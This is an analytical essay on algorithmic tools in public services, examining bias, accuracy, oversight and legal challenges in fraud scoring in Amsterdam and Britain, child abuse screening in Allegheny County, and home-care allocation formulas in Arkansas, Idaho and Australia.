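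The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, and some of the bias may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 120 of the men, a 22 percent gap would mean it wrongly flagged 146 of the women. In that case, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve it.

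In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte. The first figure is rough because city staff worked on the project alongside other jobs. If the forecast savings had been real, the project would have recovered its cost in under three months.

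Amsterdam stopped its project within months, whereas Michigan and Australia kept collecting money while evidence of mistakes accumulated. This counts against the idea that savings drove Amsterdam's project. But stopping was also easier for Amsterdam, since a model that increased investigations without finding more errors was unlikely to save €2.4 million a year.

The process was still unfair after the city stopped the pilot, because it went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that going back to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

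### The clients who did not want it

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others who speak for them. In response to the council's comments, the city cut the number of variables and dropped age, but the council remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that using an algorithm on all applications was disproportionate because only about 3 percent were fraudulent.

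De Koning replied that the council was never going to support the idea. He said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system and its members were afraid of another scandal. That explains their suspicion but doesn't answer their argument. Bodaar came closer to answering it when he described the city's aims. Until 2007 Amsterdam had sent someone to every applicant's home, and Bodaar wanted the city to check only the people who needed it. Caseworkers were already screening every application, so a more accurate model would have meant less intrusion for most people.

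On this view the dispute depends partly on whether the model works, and in the pilot it didn't. The 3 percent figure is also less decisive than it looks, because Smart Check was meant to find honest mistakes as well as fraud, and an early correction can save an applicant from a debt later. But even a perfect model would not have answered all of the council's objections. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that caseworkers discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with problems that removing bias from a fraud score would not address: benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants.

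Many people on benefits share her distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions.

De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could use much of the same technology, but the city would pay more in benefits if it worked. Amsterdam's spokesperson said the city had tried for years to trust claimants and avoid punishing mistakes, but that national law obliged it to impose penalties. Even with an unbiased fraud score, the city would still have to enforce rules it considers too harsh.

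### Britain's score for early payments

Since 2021, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a fraud model on requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the country's main means-tested benefit, and an advance lets new claimants borrow against their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £800 million in 2024–25. It used to require claimants to attend an in-person appointment before paying an advance.

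The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or refuses them. The employee does not see the score. DWP also mixes in some randomly chosen requests, so a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt. These safeguards are better than a promise of human review alone. An honest claimant whom the model refers typically waits one extra day, and a refusal does not end the claimant's Universal Credit claim.

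An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found disparities in the model's effect by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported the findings after campaigners obtained the analysis. DWP's published analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model referred people in each group in the year to March 2025, and how often staff then refused the advance. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refused the advance. A figure of 2 means twice the rate in the comparison group.

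| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP accepts that the results for older claimants and foreigners need attention. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to agree that anything was wrong with the older group's claims. The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept the model running and promised to retrain it.

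Whether the British model appears fair depends partly on the measure. Its referrals of foreigners were about as accurate as its referrals of UK nationals. But it referred foreigners 2.27 times as often, so the share of all foreign applicants it referred wrongly must also have been more than twice the share for UK nationals. The model would fail the standard that Amsterdam chose. DWP argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so fake requests can resemble honest requests from a particular group. This is plausible, but honest people in that group still face more checks.

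The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of European citizens in Britain. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified information satisfied the IMA that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, and the IMA took no further action. Amsterdam's experience makes this less reassuring, because Smart Check did not use nationality either. DWP also could not test the model for bias by race or sex, because too few of the people it referred had answered DWP's equality questions.

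The model saves little money. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. The department credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. It calculates that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraudulent requests as random sampling.

### A £14.6 billion target

DWP aims to save far more than that. Ministers have committed it to gross savings of £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31 from work on fraud, error and debt, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from 22 October. This work includes up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff and an expansion of Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct.

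In the same answer, the minister states that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". An MP had asked how many claims DWP's models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals had proved right and how the results differed between groups. She gave none of these figures. Her statement is compatible with DWP's use of the advances model, which sends requests to staff for a payment decision and does not itself open an investigation. It therefore does not mean that no model helps decide whom DWP checks.

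A month later the department was running a live test of another model, which helps staff choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). DWP says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. The stakes are higher than with advances because these reviews concern people's continuing income. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), expect the reviews to reach millions of claimants.

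DWP could in principle meet its £14.6 billion savings target without refusing anyone a correct payment, so the target does not show that the new model will take money from people who are entitled to it. DWP overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025–26, according to a summary of its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Spread evenly over six years, the target is about £2.4 billion a year, roughly a quarter of those overpayments.

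A better model could help honest claimants by sparing some of them a review. DWP has assumed that about 30 percent of the claims it reviews will be incorrect, according to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Child Poverty Action Group. At that rate, DWP would have to review a million claims to find 300,000 incorrect ones, and the other 700,000 would be correct. If a model raised the rate to 45 percent, DWP could find the same 300,000 with about 667,000 reviews, only 367,000 of them on correct claims.

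But the target gives the department a reason to use the improvement differently, either by keeping to a million reviews and correcting 450,000 claims or by lowering the cutoff and reviewing many more people. The department also has less reason to look for underpayments, which cost money to correct, or to notice when a claimant loses money by failing to answer a letter. A far smaller target guided managers at the Dutch benefits office.

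Nothing DWP has published shows that the British target has affected a model's settings. The best evidence would be a record of each cutoff, when it changed and why, together with the number of decisions that claimants later overturned. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its entry in the government's register of algorithms, DWP withholds the model's design, training data and frequency of use, citing a law-enforcement exemption. Some secrecy makes sense when fraudsters might adapt to the rules, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether DWP bases the cutoff on the risk of fraud or the savings target.

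## Allegheny County's score for child abuse reports

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score for child abuse reports since August 2016 to help decide which families to investigate. A welfare fraud score can pay for itself, but this one has no obvious way to do so, because each investigation takes staff time and foster care is expensive even after the federal government pays its share.

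Charitable foundations helped pay for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, according to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2017). *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the county investigated almost the same share of children in the tool's first two years as before. This suggests that the county did not use the tool to save money by closing more reports without a visit. If the tool is harder on poor families, money is unlikely to be the reason.

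Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist in Auckland, led the team that built the tool. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a child welfare researcher, was also on the team. Both have interests in a company that sells data consulting, which gives them a financial stake in the tool's reputation. They disclose these interests in the most favourable study of the tool's effects, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026).

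### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, police officers, relatives and anonymous callers report families to the county, which must investigate any report that meets state law's definition of abuse. The tool affects only decisions about the other 85 percent of reports, most of which allege neglect. For these, a screener recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor must approve the recommendation.

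The screener reads the allegation and then runs the tool, which draws on county records about the children, their parents, other people in the home and the alleged perpetrator. The records cover earlier reports, foster care, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction services, and the child's birth. The tool does not use race as an input. Screeners could already look up such records before 2016, but the county gave them little guidance on how to weigh the information and could not tell whether they had checked it.

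*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the tool, which the county introduced in late 2018. The builders started with 451 facts about each child and family. They used a statistical method called LASSO to drop the facts that added little to the prediction and give each of the remaining 126 a fixed weight. They trained the model on about 32,000 records of children whose families the county had investigated after reports made between 2010 and 2014. The model estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. Children in the top 5 percent for risk score 20, those in the next 5 percent score 19, and so on down to 1.

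The tool scores every child in the home but uses only the highest score. By October 2019 the rules were:

| Highest score | Children's ages | What the screener sees | Default decision | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one aged 16 or under | "High risk", without the number | Investigate | A supervisor, who must give written reasons |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | "Low risk", without the number | Do not investigate | The screener, without special approval |
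| All other cases | | The number | None | The screener decides |

The investigator who visits the family does not see the score, which limits its influence on the decision to remove a child.

Using the highest score among the children can label a report high-risk even when the child it concerns scores low. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of a report about a five-year-old who scores 5. The child's siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18, so the screener sees only that the family is high-risk. By design, about 15 percent of children score 18 or more, but the high-risk rule covered 24 percent of reports.

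### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the tool estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". But its builders trained it to predict removal from home, which is only a proxy for harm. Eubanks explained in Scientific American that they did this because the county has too few child deaths and near-deaths to train a model on. She objected that officials and judges decide which children to remove. If they remove poor children more readily than others in equal danger, the model will learn to treat poverty as a danger.

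The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, which was a worse proxy than removal, and it showed the screener whichever score was higher. The builders dropped this prediction in 2018, partly because repeated calls can come from a custody dispute and partly because callers report Black children disproportionately. In tests of the second version, slightly fewer than half of the reports it marked as high-risk led to a removal within two years.

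The score's builders matched it with records from the children's hospital that most families in the county use, rich or poor, to test whether it predicts more than officials' decisions. The odds that a child would be treated for an injury classed as abusive were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. As a check, the builders also compared the score with cancer, which a good score should not predict because neglect does not cause it. Across all children, the link with cancer was weak enough to be due to chance.

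But the check failed among children who were not Black. Their odds of cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injury. This could be a fluke, because the builders made a dozen such comparisons. It could also mean the score partly picks out children who are in poor health or use the hospital more. The builders therefore go too far when they conclude that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries, though the injury results are still evidence that it predicts some real harm.

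### Do public records make poor families look riskier?

Eubanks wrote that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". Her main objection is that the county's database records poorer parents' use of public services but not the private help wealthier parents can pay for, such as a nanny or a doctor to treat an addiction.

Suppose someone reports two parents who are recovering from addiction, one through a public clinic and the other through a private one. The tool finds a treatment record for the first parent and marks the second as having no history of treatment. The ACLU compared people in the county's data who differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of public mental health or addiction services. Those with the record scored up to three points higher. That difference would raise a child's score from 15 to 18, enough to make an investigation the default.

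The first version also used records of cash assistance and food stamps. The builders removed them from the second version only because the data had changed and no longer matched the records they had used to build the first. The second version still used other signs of poverty: whether Medicaid or private insurance had paid for the child's birth, whether the mother had finished high school, and a poverty rate, presumably that of the family's neighbourhood. The published list does not show how much weight each fact carried.

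The builders changed the statistical method and the predicted outcome when they dropped the benefit records, so dropping them was not a clean test of Eubanks's argument. The ACLU ran a better test on the version in use in 2021. It retrained the model without juvenile probation records, mental health and addiction records, or any record of whether a person had "ever" been in jail, on probation or eligible for benefits.

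It measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home above one who was not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.739 with all its data and 0.737 without the probation records. Leaving out all three groups of facts lowered accuracy by less than 0.01. Without the probation records, the model also labelled over 10 percent fewer families with such records as high-risk.

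The ACLU concludes that using these facts is a policy choice, since the county's score would be almost as accurate without them. That is a strong argument for dropping them. But accuracy may have barely fallen because other facts in the model carry much of the same information, as happened with nationality in Amsterdam. If so, dropping these facts would help some families but leave most of the bias against the poor in place.

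The benefit records may also do little to distinguish one reported family from another, because most of them have one. The ACLU found at least one record of eligibility for public benefits for 97 percent of reported Black households and 80 percent of other reported households. If having a record raises a family's score, this mainly helps the families without one, who make up 20 percent of non-Black households and 3 percent of Black ones.

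Poor families might also score higher because poverty itself may cause some maltreatment, as research cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues suggests. If it does, even a model with perfect records on both rich and poor families would give poor children higher scores on average. Those scores could be accurate, but the same research suggests that some of these families need money more than an investigation.

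Researchers could separate real danger from extra record-keeping by comparing injuries among children with the same score whose families do and do not appear in the benefit records. If children whose families appear in the records suffered fewer injuries, the tool would be overstating their risk. The tool's builders published their hospital results by race but not by income, so those results do not show whether it does.

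### The gap between Black and white children

Most published tests concern race. Black people make up 13.5 percent of the county's population, but about half of all reports involve a Black child. Much of the inequality therefore arises before a screener answers the call, as Eubanks pointed out, and no screening tool can correct it.

Stapleton and colleagues, who did not help build the tool, compared the decisions screeners made with those the tool would have made alone. Their figures cover reports from 2015 to mid-2018 in which screeners had a choice:

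| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

They concluded that screeners had corrected much of the tool's racial disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the last row describes a system nobody used, since the county always meant people to make the decision. The hypothetical rule would also have led to investigations of 58 percent of all children, many more than the screeners chose to investigate.

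But a similar gap appears at the higher cutoff that the county did use. In the same data, the tool marked 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children for mandatory investigation. The ACLU got almost the same result from older reports and a later version of the model, which would have labelled 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others high-risk. Family size did not explain the difference. So the tool gives Black families high scores more often, though this alone does not prove that the scores overstate their risk.

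It is fairer to compare screeners' decisions before and after they had the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, made between January 2010 and September 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced. Among reports with similar scores and allegations, it fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

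Before the tool, reports involving Black children were also 3.7 points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and this gap fell by 1.9 points afterward. Something else might have changed in the county in 2016, so the researchers also used abuse reports, which the county always investigates, as a comparison group. That method gave a similar reduction of 1.7 points, which fell just short of statistical significance.

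The two studies found similar gaps in investigations after the tool arrived, about 7.6 points in one and 7.1 in the other, but different gaps before it. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports starting in 2010, whereas Stapleton and colleagues counted children starting in 2015. If the gap had already been closing by 2015, the tool would explain less of the improvement, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the earlier years. They found that the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again, though the improvement lasted among high-scoring reports, where investigation was usually the default.

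The racial gap narrowed most where the tool limited screeners' discretion most, which is evidence against Eubanks's warning that limiting their discretion could make racial injustice worse.

The study does not show that the tool became easier on the poor, because the researchers did not report results by income. The racial gap seems to have narrowed partly because screeners investigated more white families with high scores. If those families were mostly poor, the county could have reduced racial inequality while treating rich and poor families more unequally.

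They do report fewer mistakes for both races. The share of reports that screeners closed but that were followed by a court-ordered removal of a child within six months fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black families and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white families. Investigations that led to no removal became slightly rarer overall but more common among high-scoring families. Like the score, these measures have the weakness of treating removal as proof of danger.

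*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere, gives some independent support. It randomly varied whether child protection workers could see a risk score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues, citing an earlier paper on the experiment, report that fewer children also went to hospital with injuries. *Better Together?* found no evidence that workers' decisions differed by families' socioeconomic status. But only about 4 percent of the children in the experiment were Black, and the tool had no default like Allegheny's.

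### What screeners do with the number

For a time, a technical fault gave some Allegheny families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that screeners had moved closer to the tool's recommendations after it arrived, but were less likely to follow them when the score was wrong, which showed that they were not simply obeying the tool. They were about as willing to overrule it for Black children as for white ones. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists other papers that Chouldechova has written with the tool's builders.

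Child welfare workers may ignore scores for reasons similar to Eubanks's. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on a family's history and took no account of context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score. If Allegheny's screeners behave the same way, the score will matter most at the top of the scale, where the county also requires a supervisor to justify closing a report.

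### The county's defence and the federal inquiry

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the tool supports professional judgment and quickly analyses records that would take staff a long time to read. It also cites an ethics review it commissioned, which found the tool appropriate mainly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. According to the department, the reviewers thought that refusing to use the most accurate method would raise ethical problems of its own.

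That defence depends on the tool's accuracy, and the evidence for it is less settled than the county suggests. In April 2022 county staff told Stapleton and colleagues that their data contained errors, including duplicate entries for some children, and sent a corrected set. The tool had appeared 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better. The difference in racial disparity between the tool and the screeners hardly changed.

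The county was less forthcoming with the ACLU. It supplied data and model weights, but the ACLU asked twice in early 2023 for comment on the findings and had received none when the audit came out.

Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* reported that the US Justice Department was looking into the tool at about that time because of concerns about how it treated people with disabilities or mental illness. It is unclear how far the inquiry went or whether it has ended. The concern has a basis, because by 2023 the county was using a third version of the tool that again included diagnoses among its inputs. The builders had dropped most mental health facts from the second version because the county changed how it classified diagnoses.

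Oregon stopped using a similar tool and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of fears about racial bias. Allegheny kept its tool, and in October 2026 the county still described it on its website as part of its screening process and said it had advised other places on building theirs.

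## Arkansas's formula for hours of home care

Allegheny's screeners can overrule their score, sometimes with a supervisor's approval. Arkansas nurses used to decide how much help disabled people received at home, but in January 2016 the state began setting the hours by formula and did not let the nurses overrule it.

The formula applied to ARChoices, a Medicaid programme for frail older people and adults with physical disabilities. The programme pays aides to help them wash, dress, eat and get out of bed, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. Because it is part of Medicaid, cuts to it fell on poor people. The dispute is over whether the cuts came from a wish to save money, faulty software or an attempt to share out care more evenly.

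### From answers to hours

Until 2013 a state nurse visited each person, asked roughly 30 questions and decided how many hours of care to allow. The limit was 56 hours a week for younger people and in practice 48 for older ones. The Department of Human Services then introduced ArPath, a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but nurses still chose the hours. From 2016 they only filled in the answers. Software sorted each person into one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups", and everyone in a group received the same number of hours, according to *ARChoices*, a 2017 guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who fought the change.

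InterRAI, a nonprofit network of health researchers, designed the sorting rules. Only about 60 items affected the result, Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article for The Verge. These items included diagnoses, treatments such as dialysis, and how much help a person needed with eating or using the toilet. Nurses scored that help from 0 for "independent" to 6 for "total dependence", and the software ran the scores through a kind of flowchart.

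Suppose the flowchart gives a woman 35 hours a week if she scores 4 for using the toilet ("extensive assistance"), but 25 if she scores 3 ("limited assistance"). If last year's nurse scored her 4 and this year's scores her 3, she loses about 43 hours a month although her condition has not changed. These hours are invented, but a one-point difference on one of a handful of questions did cut some real recipients' care by dozens of hours a month.

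Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the challenge, said he had seen wildly different scores for people whose condition had not changed. One assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee client. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who heads InterRAI, told Lecher that studies suggest such large differences are rare.

### Ethel Jacobs in court

Legal Aid filed a federal lawsuit in 2016, and one of the plaintiffs was Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman who had lost hours under the formula. Fries came to court that October to explain how the formula worked. De Liban asked Fries whether he could sort a person's assessment into a group himself, and Fries went through Jacobs's answers.

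After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. Fries and the software had reached different results from the same answers by the nurse. The department agreed to restore Jacobs's hours.

The department was unlikely to find the mistake on its own. Craig Cloud, who ran the division in charge of ARChoices, and senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

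The contractor that ran the software, the Center for Information Management, had used a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people wrong results, lowering hours for most of them. The company's president accepted blame for the cerebral palsy mistake but said that, as far as the company knew, it had been right to use the version without diabetes.

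Fries did not regard the missing diabetes items as an error either. He called the choice between the two versions very marginal, and New York used the same version as Arkansas. But he reported to the state that the omission had hurt about 19 percent of recipients, and that the more common version fitted Arkansas slightly better.

### The cuts that correct code would have left

A department review in May 2016 found that 47 percent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The diabetes omission hurt 19 percent, or about 1,600 people. Even if all of them would otherwise have kept their hours, about 2,400 people would still have lost some. Subtracting the hundreds affected by the cerebral palsy mistake leaves well over a thousand people whose cuts had nothing to do with either fault. The true number was probably higher, since some people affected by a fault would have lost hours anyway.

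Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. The coding mistake may explain part of that cut. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the formula allowed most recipients fewer than 40 hours, with more for people who met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine or intravenous feeding. Unless Dobbs met one of those criteria, she would still have lost more than 16 of those 24 hours if the formula had been coded correctly.

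These remaining cuts came from the number of hours Arkansas assigned to each group. InterRAI's formula sets only how much care each group gets relative to the others. If three groups have weights of 1, 2 and 3, a state that allows 12 hours per unit gives them 12, 24 and 36 hours. A state that uses the same code and sorting but allows 18 hours per unit gives them 18, 36 and 54.

The department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours, so outsiders cannot check whether the hours matched people's needs. The formula allowed up to 81 hours a week, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for that many.

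Arkansas also chose to make the change abruptly. Fries said he advises states to let existing recipients keep their hours or to adjust them gradually, and to give staff some discretion to change the result. He told Lecher that Arkansas officials did not listen and that what they did was "really stupid".

### Who gained, and whether the state did

State officials said a substantial share of recipients had gained hours, but the department gave no figures for the size of the gains or losses. Without the total hours before and after the change, it is impossible to tell whether Arkansas redistributed care or reduced it.

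About 100 people went to Legal Aid in the first year or so. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost between 20 and 60 percent of them. This group is not typical, because people who gain hours have no reason to call a lawyer. But the 40-hour limit for most recipients would have taken the most hours from those who had been getting the most care, who were generally the most disabled.

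Federal funding and the cost of nursing homes weakened the state's financial incentive to cut hours. The federal government paid 70 cents of every dollar spent on ARChoices, so the state kept only 30 cents of each dollar it cut. The department estimated that a recipient cost Medicaid an average of $18,170 a year, including $8,504 for the programme's own services, while someone in a nursing home cost $50,100. A 20 percent cut in those services would save about $1,700 per person, but the saving would disappear if one in 20 of the people affected moved to a nursing home as a result.

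Officials sometimes pursue short-term savings that cost more later, so this does not rule out a financial motive. But no savings target like Robodebt's has become public in Arkansas. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours. The state also argued that leaving the decision to nurses invited favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of favouritism.

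### The Ledgerwood cases

Jacobs's fellow plaintiff was Bradley Ledgerwood, a city council member with cerebral palsy whose mother had given up her job to care for him. The state paid her for the hours the programme allowed.

In the federal judgment, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (Marshall, 2016), Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. found that the department had not given Jacobs proper notice of the cut, but rejected her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards for setting hours. Marshall later called that claim "the core of the case". Jacobs had died by July 2017, when he ordered the state to pay half the fees her lawyers had requested. The department rewrote its notices and went back to using the formula.

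In January 2017 seven recipients sued in state court, arguing that the department had never properly told the public it was adopting the formula. Cloud, who later could not explain the formula, had filled in the department's *Financial Impact Statement* for the new rules. Its short title lists several programme changes, including "ARChoices-New-15", but does not mention the formula.

The recipients said they had lost an average of 43 percent of their hours, according to the majority opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, published on Justia. They described going without food, staying in soiled clothes and facing a greater risk of falls, according to a case summary by the legal research site Midpage. A judge temporarily barred the department from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017.

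In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it properly adopted the rule. Within days the department got legislators' approval for an emergency rule, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported. The department was then held in contempt of court, but the state Supreme Court overturned that order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp, dissenting, wrote that the department "appears to have circumvented" the ban, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

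These rulings were about what the department had told people. No court decided that the formula measured need badly or that the hours were too few, so in principle Arkansas could have kept the formula and the hours by announcing them properly.

Of 196 people who appealed to the department at one stage, nine won, a reversal rate of under 5 percent. In Michigan, 92 percent of the fraud findings people appealed were reversed. The low rate in Arkansas is poor evidence that the decisions there were right, because neither recipients nor hearing officers knew about the coding faults. When officials discovered the cerebral palsy mistake, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their rights. One eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

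Arkansas stopped using the formula after 2018. De Liban's account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, says 30 percent of the people on the programme were found ineligible for any care under its simpler replacement, and many lost their care before they could appeal. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three disabled people (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

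### Idaho's discarded records

Idaho built its own formula to set yearly dollar budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When a new version took effect around 2011, some people's budgets fell by as much as 42 percent, and the state refused to reveal the calculation, calling it a "trade secret" (The Markup, 2020).

The lawsuit that followed made the calculation public. In his 2016 decision in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill described how the software started with a fixed sum for each person and then adjusted it. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other needs.

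The state had derived these amounts from old records, most of which it could not use. It started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Others lacked information or had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a $24 million budget for a single person. The software used 733 records. Winmill put the unused share at 66 percent, but by his counts it was 79 percent.

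The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound sample. Winmill thought so many known errors made unknown ones likely, and the state's own analyst had found one region substantially underrepresented. Officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10 to 15 percent of people. Staff could reconsider a budget until the state abolished that step, and 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered went up. The state knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so, and on legal advice it stopped testing the tool during the lawsuit.

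Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating the Constitution. His ruling went further than the Arkansas ones because it addressed the quality of the calculation itself. But he refused to require Idaho to ignore its budget, writing that "no state entitlement comes without budgetary limitations".

The two sides settled later in 2016. By November 2025 Idaho still had no fair replacement in place, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court had appointed a special master to speed up the work.

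### Dividing a fixed budget

A good argument for formulas of this kind is that they can give people with equal needs equal hours. Suppose a programme has 100 hours a week for two people with equal needs, and a generous nurse gives one of them 60 while a stricter nurse gives the other 40. A formula that gives each of them 50 takes 10 hours from the first person, and that cut is fair. Fries similarly told Lecher that everybody arguably ought to get much more care, but that an algorithm helps officials do what they can with the money they have.

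The argument depends on the total staying the same, which Arkansas never showed. It also depends on nurses assessing people consistently. A formula guarantees that two people with the same answers get the same hours, but not that two nurses will record the same answers for the same person. If they don't, some of the inconsistency moves from the setting of hours to the assessment, where it is harder to see.

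### Australia's aged care tool

Australia made the same kind of change nationally on 1 November 2025, when it launched Support at Home, which funds care for older people in their own homes. Unlike Medicaid, the program is open to people of any income, though they may have to pay part of the cost.

An assessor enters a person's details into the Integrated Assessment Tool, using up to 11 standard clinical tests, such as tests of memory or mobility. The tool's algorithm first takes into account what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex. It assigns the person one of eight levels, which were worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year when the programme began, according to the care provider Trilogy Care. The algorithm does not use the assessor's free-text notes, although staff use them to plan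 the person's care.

Assessors can override the tool's result to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but they cannot change someone's level of ongoing support, for example from 3 to 4. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released its prepared answers to assessors' questions under freedom of information law. In them, the department makes no exception for Indigenous Australians and says that people who disagree can ask for a review within 28 days.

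This was a change from earlier plans. In a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people, assessors could override the tool. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reported that guidance issued in May 2025 had also let assessors adjust its results. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had meant to build.

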